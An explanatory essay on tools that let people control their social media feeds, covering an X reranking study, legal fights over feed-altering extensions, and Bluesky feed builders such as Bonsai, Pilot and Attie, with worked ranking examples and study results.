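People who stay on X or Facebook can't install a custom feed, but they can install a browser extension that changes the page after the platform has sent it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, by Piccardi and colleagues, describes a study that used this method on X during the 2024 American election campaign. Each time a participant loaded "For You", X sent a batch of 35 posts, five of them advertisements. The extension intercepted the batch before it appeared and extracted the text. Software on the researchers' server picked out the political posts, scored them for hostility and sent back a new order.

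The ten-day experiment involved 1,256 people. Showing them less hostility towards political opponents warmed their feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and showing them more cooled those feelings by a similar amount. The effect was modest, but the researchers produced it without X's help by reordering posts that X had already chosen, so a company that wanted a less hostile feed could do at least as much.

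An extension has fewer posts to choose from than a custom feed. It receives 30 ordinary posts out of the millions that X could have sent. It can push an insult down the page, but it can't bring up a friend's photo that X left out of the batch. Greenwood and Garg quote Piccardi and colleagues' own statement that, without the full inventory, raising posts is harder than lowering them. The extension also worked only in Chrome and Edge, whereas most people read X on a phone. And X can break such a tool at any time by changing the format of its pages.

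The legal position of these tools is even less secure. In 2021 the British developer Louis Barclay released Unfollow Everything, an extension that automatically unfollowed all of a person's friends, groups and pages on Facebook. Users remained friends with everyone, but their News Feed was empty, and they could then follow a few accounts again or leave it that way. Facebook already let users unfollow each account by hand, so the tool only saved them several hours of clicking. Facebook closed Barclay's accounts and sent him a legal letter demanding that he withdraw the tool, which he did.

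Facebook's general concern was reasonable. Software that acts on someone's account can also steal from it, and an extension that reads a feed sees posts by friends who never agreed to share them with it. But Unfollow Everything needed very little of that access. A platform worried about security could offer its own bulk unfollow button, or review outside tools and approve the safe ones.

In May 2024 Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, sued Meta before releasing a new version of the tool. He asked a court in California to declare that Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, also protects people who make filtering software. The judge dismissed the case that November without deciding the question, because Zuckerman had not yet built the tool, but left him free to sue again. A developer can publish a feed on Bluesky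 within a day, but one in Zuckerman's position has to finish the software and risk Meta's response before learning whether the law allows it.

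## Feeds that people build or describe themselves

Anyone can publish a custom feed on Bluesky, but few people do. Most people can't write a program that ranks posts, but several newer tools do that for them. A harder problem is that many people can't say in advance what they want to see.

*Social Media Feed Elicitation* calls this the "articulation gap". Someone who asks for funny posts probably hasn't decided how much sarcasm to allow, or whether jokes about politics count. One participant asked for very funny videos with good editing, then preferred a feed with more political satire. The participant hadn't mentioned satire, so a tool that followed the request exactly would have disappointed them.

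### Rule builders

SkyFeed and Graze let people build a feed in a visual editor by choosing where posts come from, filtering them by word, account or text pattern, and setting the sort order. Graze's *Bluesky Custom Feeds* reports company totals of 6,500 feeds and 12 million users, presumably including people who only read the feeds.

These editors require no programming, but users still have to think like programmers, and each fix to a rule requires them to guess which words strangers will use. Suppose a reader in Leeds wants local news. A rule that keeps posts containing "Leeds" also lets in many posts about Leeds United, so the reader excludes "football", "match" and "goal". An argument about a player's transfer fee that uses none of those words still gets through, while a report on roadworks that names only the street never appears.

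Surf, an app from Flipboard, avoids some of this by sorting posts into topics. According to *ATmosphere Report*, a reader can add an account to a feed but see only its posts on one topic. For example, they could see a biologist's posts about fungi but not those about football, which an ordinary follow doesn't allow.

### Bonsai

Researchers at Princeton University went further with Bonsai, a tool that lets people describe a whole feed in ordinary language. *What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants funny posts about dogs and news of the football club Arsenal, but nothing distressing or political. Bonsai turns such a description into a Bluesky feed in four stages.

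1. **Planning.** A language model turns the description into a few search words, such as "dogs" and "football", and looks them up in a database of about 1,800 feeds, lists and sets of accounts. It suggests sources and a list of topics to include or limit, which the reader can edit.
2. **Sourcing.** The software collects up to 100 posts from the past four days from each source, then checks for new ones every 30 minutes.
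3. **Curating.** The language model GPT-4o compares each post, including any pictures, with the reader's preferences and gives it a score from 0 to 10. Posts that score 0 disappear.
4. **Ranking.** The software orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, in proportions the reader chooses.

For the last stage, the software makes three separate rankings of the posts and combines each post's positions:

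total = *a* × relevance position + *b* × recency position + *c* × popularity position

The post with the lowest total comes first. The reader sets *a*, *b* and *c* by picking a style such as "Focused", which favours relevance, or "Fresh", which favours recency. Only positions count, so the most popular post is one place ahead of the next on popularity, whether it has ten more likes or 10,000 more. This gives a viral post much less of an advantage than a formula that added up likes would.

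*Bonsai* reports a trial with 15 Bluesky users, all but one of them academics, who used the tool for a median of 11 days in summer 2025. They built 36 feeds. Twenty covered several topics, often to replace the person's main feed, and the rest covered a single interest such as college sports or video game development. Fifteen of the 36 feeds included instructions to reduce or remove something, such as "outrage-farming content".

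Participants liked the filtering most. One had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky without getting rid of politics, but Bonsai could show a scientist's research posts and leave out their political ones. Another participant appreciated being able to reply to or like a post without worrying about how that would affect the feed. Some had followed colleagues out of politeness and were glad that those colleagues' posts no longer filled their feeds.

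To check the feeds' accuracy, the researchers asked seven people to compare samples of posts with the instructions behind them. The raters judged 70 percent of the posts relevant, 16 percent not relevant and 7 percent to be posts that the reader had specifically asked not to see. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Pilot

Bonsai's settings are on a separate website, so a reader who sees an annoying post has to leave Bluesky to adjust the feed. Goyal and colleagues' tool, Pilot, puts the controls inside the feed. A reader can click on a word or an author in a post and choose to see more, less or none of it. The reader can also type a request, which a language model converts into rules that take effect only if the reader accepts them.

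In a first study, seven people built feeds from sources, filters and weights. They used filters when they were certain about something and weights when they only had a leaning. They mostly created exclusions right after seeing an unwanted post. Their main difficulty was that the rules matched words, while they were thinking about meanings. One participant wanted less politics but couldn't find keywords that captured it, so they lowered the priority of particular authors instead.

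For the second study, Goyal and colleagues added rules that match topics, and ten people compared three versions of Pilot. The simplest had only buttons for rating posts. The middle one added filters, typed requests and a visible list of rules. The most complete one also showed why each post appeared, how many posts each rule affected and a history that people could roll back.

More controls didn't always mean more effort. Four participants found one of the simpler versions more demanding than a fuller one, largely because it was harder to get the result they wanted. One person emptied the whole feed by excluding a dietary term as a keyword, then restored it by changing the rule to match the topic instead. But the number of participants who said the controls got in the way of reading rose from one with the simplest version to three with the middle one and five with the fullest.

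Quick reactions also caused trouble later. Goyal and colleagues use "preference debt" to mean the work of cleaning up rules that no longer match what the person wants. One participant expected to mess up the feed with the rating buttons and then return every couple of days to repair it.

### One request, from sentence to ranked posts

Suppose the reader in Leeds types "more local news, less outrage" into Pilot. The language model's instructions tell it to turn "more" into a positive weight, "less" into a negative one and "no" into a filter. It might therefore propose +2 for local news and −2 for outrage, and the reader accepts both. The same model has already given each post up to five topic tags, and the software compares the rules with those tags. It then calculates

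priority = −*g* × ln(2 + age in hours) + sum of the weights that match

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so a post loses priority quickly at first and then more slowly. The reader sets *g*, which controls how much age matters, by choosing "Balanced" (1.8), "Fresh first" (2.8) or "Timeless" (0.5). The table applies the formula to four invented posts, assuming the software tags them all as the reader would. The highest priority comes first, so a post with −1.50 ranks above one with −1.98.

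| Post | Age | Matching weights | Balanced, before the request | Balanced, after the request | Fresh first, after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report on a bus route closing | 5 hours | +2 | −3.50 | −1.50 | −3.45 |
| Resident's furious post about the closure | 1 hour | +2, −2 | −1.98 | −1.98 | −3.08 |
| Stranger's furious post about national politics | 1 hour | −2 | −1.98 | −3.98 | −5.08 |
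| Friend's holiday photo | 3 hours | None | −2.90 | −2.90 | −4.51 |

With "Balanced", the newspaper report moves from last place to first and the stranger's rant drops to the bottom, which is probably what the reader wanted. With "Fresh first", the resident's furious post ranks first, because its two weights cancel out and it is newer than the report. If the reader had typed "no outrage", both furious posts would have disappeared. The reader may not have considered these differences when typing the five-word request.

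The tags are a more serious weakness because they describe a post's topic, and outrage is usually a matter of tone. The resident's post might be tagged "buses" and "Leeds" and avoid the penalty, while a calm essay about outrage on social media could receive it. A sober report headlined "Anger over hospital closure" might also lose two points and rank below the holiday photo, even though it is the kind of local news the reader wanted.

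Bonsai handles tone better than Pilot because its language model compares each post directly with the request. If Bonsai files outrage under "show less often", the model is instructed to leave out such posts unless it judges them particularly relevant or good. Bonsai therefore usually removes furious posts when a user asks for less outrage, whereas Pilot ranks them lower.

A request for "local" posts can fail before ranking begins, since neither tool can rank posts it hasn't collected. One Bonsai participant asked for posts from people nearby and got a feed of strangers, because the tool had no data on users' locations. It produced a best guess with no notice that it couldn't fulfill the request. The participant gave up on the idea and built a more successful feed about magazines and print media.

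### Interviewing the reader

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, people describe the feed they want by answering a language model's questions, first about the feed's purpose, then about its topics, and finally about the tone and style of its posts. After each answer, they mark the preference as mild, normal or essential. One participant wanted news about "my community" and, when asked which city or region that meant, answered north-east Ohio. That answer led to a feed with more local news and fewer irrelevant weather alerts.

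The researchers tested the method on 400 Americans recruited through paid survey sites. Everyone first wrote a description of a feed. Half then did the interview, and the other half wrote a second description with a list of things to consider. The software built a feed from each description using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants rated the top 20 posts from each of their two unlabeled feeds.

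More people preferred the interview feed than preferred their original one, while the written guidance made almost no difference. The posts themselves improved modestly. People liked 56 percent of the posts in the interview feed, up from 50 percent in the original, and disliked 22 percent, down from 28. In a feed of 20 posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked.

The interview was no more mentally demanding than writing the second description, and people found it slightly less frustrating. It also seems to have made them more critical. They rated even their original feeds lower than the other group did, perhaps because answering questions had given them a clearer idea of what they wanted.

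Requests can also be too detailed. Some participants called their interview feed "extremely repetitive". One Star Wars fan got more Star Wars posts from the original description than from the interview, because the extra preferences diluted the one that mattered. People also often copied the software's suggestions into their answers, which saves typing but makes it hard to tell whether they already had those preferences or got them from the software.

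### Attie

Bluesky brought a similar idea to the public in late March 2026 with Attie, an app that builds feeds from plain-language requests. Jay Graber, Bluesky's founder, presented it at a developers' conference. The Next Web (2026) reported that Attie ran on Anthropic's Claude model and was invitation-only, with a waiting list for everyone else. Attie's feeds also work in other apps that use Bluesky's protocol.

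*Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds* quotes TechCrunch's explanation that Attie draws on what people have posted and liked, which is public on Bluesky, as well as on what they ask for. This should help with vague requests, since someone who often posts about Leeds may not have to say where "local" is. It also means that past behaviour influences a feed that readers may think is based only on their description.

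Attie has since moved beyond feeds. In July it gained Quests, a research mode that analyses trends and communities on the network, according to Begeek's *Avec Attie, Bluesky veut aider les utilisateurs à comprendre le web social* (2026). *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 16 October that people could also use the app to make quizzes, polls, games and dashboards and publish them as websites, but still called it experimental. Begeek links the changes to Bluesky's slowing growth and its search for income. When Attie launched, heise's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds* reported that the company hadn't decided whether to charge for it.

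Many Bluesky users were unenthusiastic about Attie from the start, according to MediaCat UK's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. Half baked's *thoughts on attie* (2026), written in October by a developer who likes both AI tools and Bluesky's protocol, calls Attie poorly built and the wrong product for the company. This is one person's opinion, and an awkward interface would be easier to fix than a product that was a bad idea. Bluesky could learn more from a test like the one with 400 people, in which users compare Attie's feeds with Discover, Bluesky's own recommended feed, without knowing which is which.

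### Whether these feeds keep the benefits of personalisation

Learned ranking finds things people didn't know to ask for, adapts as their interests change and requires almost no effort from them. A user-described feed has to come reasonably close on all three to appeal to more than a few enthusiasts.

Bonsai does fairly well on discovery. Several participants found accounts, newspapers and subjects they hadn't seen elsewhere on Bluesky. But the tool looks only in the sources it has chosen, whereas a learned system can search every recent post for something that similar people enjoyed. Readers also can't ask for a subject they have never heard of. Bluesky's recommendations were a weak baseline, as *Bonsai* acknowledges, so the tool might compare less well with TikTok.

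Described feeds adapt less well than feeds based on behaviour. Bonsai keeps adding new posts, but it chooses them using the same preferences until the reader edits them. This helps someone who replies angrily to a stranger and doesn't want more of the same, but someone who takes up beekeeping has to edit their preferences again. One participant complained that the feed couldn't learn from behaviour, and admitted to wanting more control while still being lazy.

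Effort is the most common objection to these tools, and the Bonsai trial partly supports it. Four of the 15 participants worked on their feeds and thought the results were worth the effort. Five were content with their first attempt and made few changes. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either stopped using it or started again with a different one. An experienced feed builder said that Bonsai produced in five minutes what would have taken hours with other tools. That comparison matters to people who already build feeds, but most people would compare Bonsai with TikTok, which they can open and use without any setup.

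On Bluesky, one person can describe a good feed for Leeds and thousands of others can use it without describing their own. A reader could also take someone else's description and change one line, which is much easier than starting from scratch.

### Learned ranking within limits the reader sets

Several of these weaknesses come from making the reader specify everything. A hybrid feed would let the reader set a few limits and leave the rest to a learned model. People in both the Bonsai and Pilot studies asked for things such a feed could provide. Six of Pilot's ten participants wanted more variety or balance, but they couldn't use its controls to ask for that because each rule applied to one kind of post rather than to the overall mix. One participant wanted about a tenth of the feed to ignore their preferences.

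Suppose the Leeds reader sees 20 posts at a time and asks for at least five with local news. The learned model scores all the candidates, and its top 20 include only two local posts. The software replaces the three lowest-scoring posts on other subjects with the next three highest-scoring local posts.

| | Scores of the three posts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | 0.31, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.91 |
| Added | 0.24, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.66 |

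If the original 20 posts had a combined score of 8, the limit lowers it by 0.25, or about 3 percent of the predicted engagement. These numbers are invented, but an app could easily calculate the real ones and show them to the reader. The reduction would be small in a big city and larger in a village where hardly anyone posts.

A minimum number of local posts doesn't control which ones appear, though. The model would fill those places with the posts most likely to get a reaction, and some days those might be five arguments about parking. To avoid this, the reader would also have to limit outrage or ask for the local posts in time order. A hybrid therefore still needs good labels for tone and place, but it needs fewer instructions than a feed with no learned model.

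Hybrids could also adapt by asking readers before changing the rules. If someone opened several posts about beekeeping, the app could offer to add the subject permanently or for a month. Goyal and colleagues suggest that temporary preferences could expire and that the software could point out rules that contradict each other. Occasional prompts like these would reduce preference debt if people could dismiss them easily.

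Some of this already exists. *MySky*, by Jonathan Stray (AT Protocol, September 2026), presents a ranked Bluesky feed with a settings panel that shows the whole ranking process as it runs. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, 2026) proposes recommendation systems that people could copy, modify and compare side by side. Comparing feeds this way would particularly help with the articulation gap, since most people find it easier to choose between two feeds than to describe one.

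Large platforms could offer hybrids too, and Meta's plain-language settings are a step in that direction. But on those platforms the company decides how much a user's request affects the ranking. *Bonsai* warns of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to rarely used controls while leaving its ranking mostly unchanged.

### The cost of reading every post

Bonsai's method would take a lot of computation on a large network because a language model has to compare each reader's candidate posts with that reader's wishes. If 10,000 people each had 1,000 candidates a day, the model would make 10 million comparisons. Many readers would have the same candidates. If there were only 200,000 distinct posts, a system like Pilot's could tag each one once and reuse the tags for everybody, which would take 200,000 operations, or one-fiftieth as many.

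Tagging loses the tone of a post unless the tags include it. A sensible compromise would be to use shared tags to narrow each reader's candidates to 100 posts, then have a model read only those closely. In the example, this adds a million comparisons to the 200,000 tags but still takes about one-eighth of the computation needed to read every post for every reader. *Bonsai* and *Social Media Feed Elicitation* suggest similar savings from using language models to work out what people want and less computationally demanding models to do most of the sorting.

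### Narrow feeds and another opaque model

People who describe their own feeds may ask to hear from those who agree with them. Milli and colleagues found a similar pattern in feeds they built from Twitter users' ratings, which contained fewer partisan posts mainly because they showed fewer from the other side. One Bonsai participant felt that every feed creates an echo chamber, but said "it just feels bad to explicitly write these rules". Another asked for trustworthy and neutral news sources, but not conservative ones.

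That discomfort may be useful, because a person who has to write "no conservative outlets" knows the rule exists and can delete it. Learned ranking can produce an equally narrow feed without a written rule. Described feeds can also broaden what people see, and some Pilot participants asked for variety. But none of the three studies measured whether people's feeds became more or less politically varied, so the worry is unresolved.

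Bonsai's designers instructed its language model to include neutral posts liberally, partly to avoid echo chambers. This is probably good for most readers, but it is an editorial decision by the designers, and someone who wanted a feed only about Arsenal might be puzzled by the results.

A wider objection is that these tools replace one opaque model with another. Readers can inspect their own requests, but not how a language model decides that a post about parking counts as outrage. Some Bonsai participants distrusted the tool for this reason, and one wanted its code to be public. Pilot reduces the problem by keeping the language model out of the final ranking. The same rules and tags always produce the same order, and the fullest version shows which rules affected each post. The model still chooses the tags, so tagging errors can affect the feed.

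Readers can check whether the model follows instructions without understanding its inner workings. Goyal and colleagues propose testing whether a change to a visible preference reliably changes later rankings. A reader could do a simple version by removing the rule against outrage, comparing the two feeds, and then restoring the rule. A learned feed on a closed platform rarely allows such a clean comparison.

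### Who has tried these tools

The Bonsai and Pilot studies involved about 30 people in total, mostly academics or people working or studying in science and technology. They volunteered to try a new way of controlling feeds, so they were probably more patient with it than most people would be. The studies are good for learning what goes wrong and why, but they can't show how many ordinary users would want such a tool.

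The 400 people in the interview experiment gave a better test of ordinary interest, because they were regular users of X who joined for the payment. But they saw their feeds only once, and a feed can seem refreshing in its first week simply because it is different. The other studies were short too. Nobody in the Bonsai trial used it for more than 25 days, and each Pilot session lasted little more than an hour.
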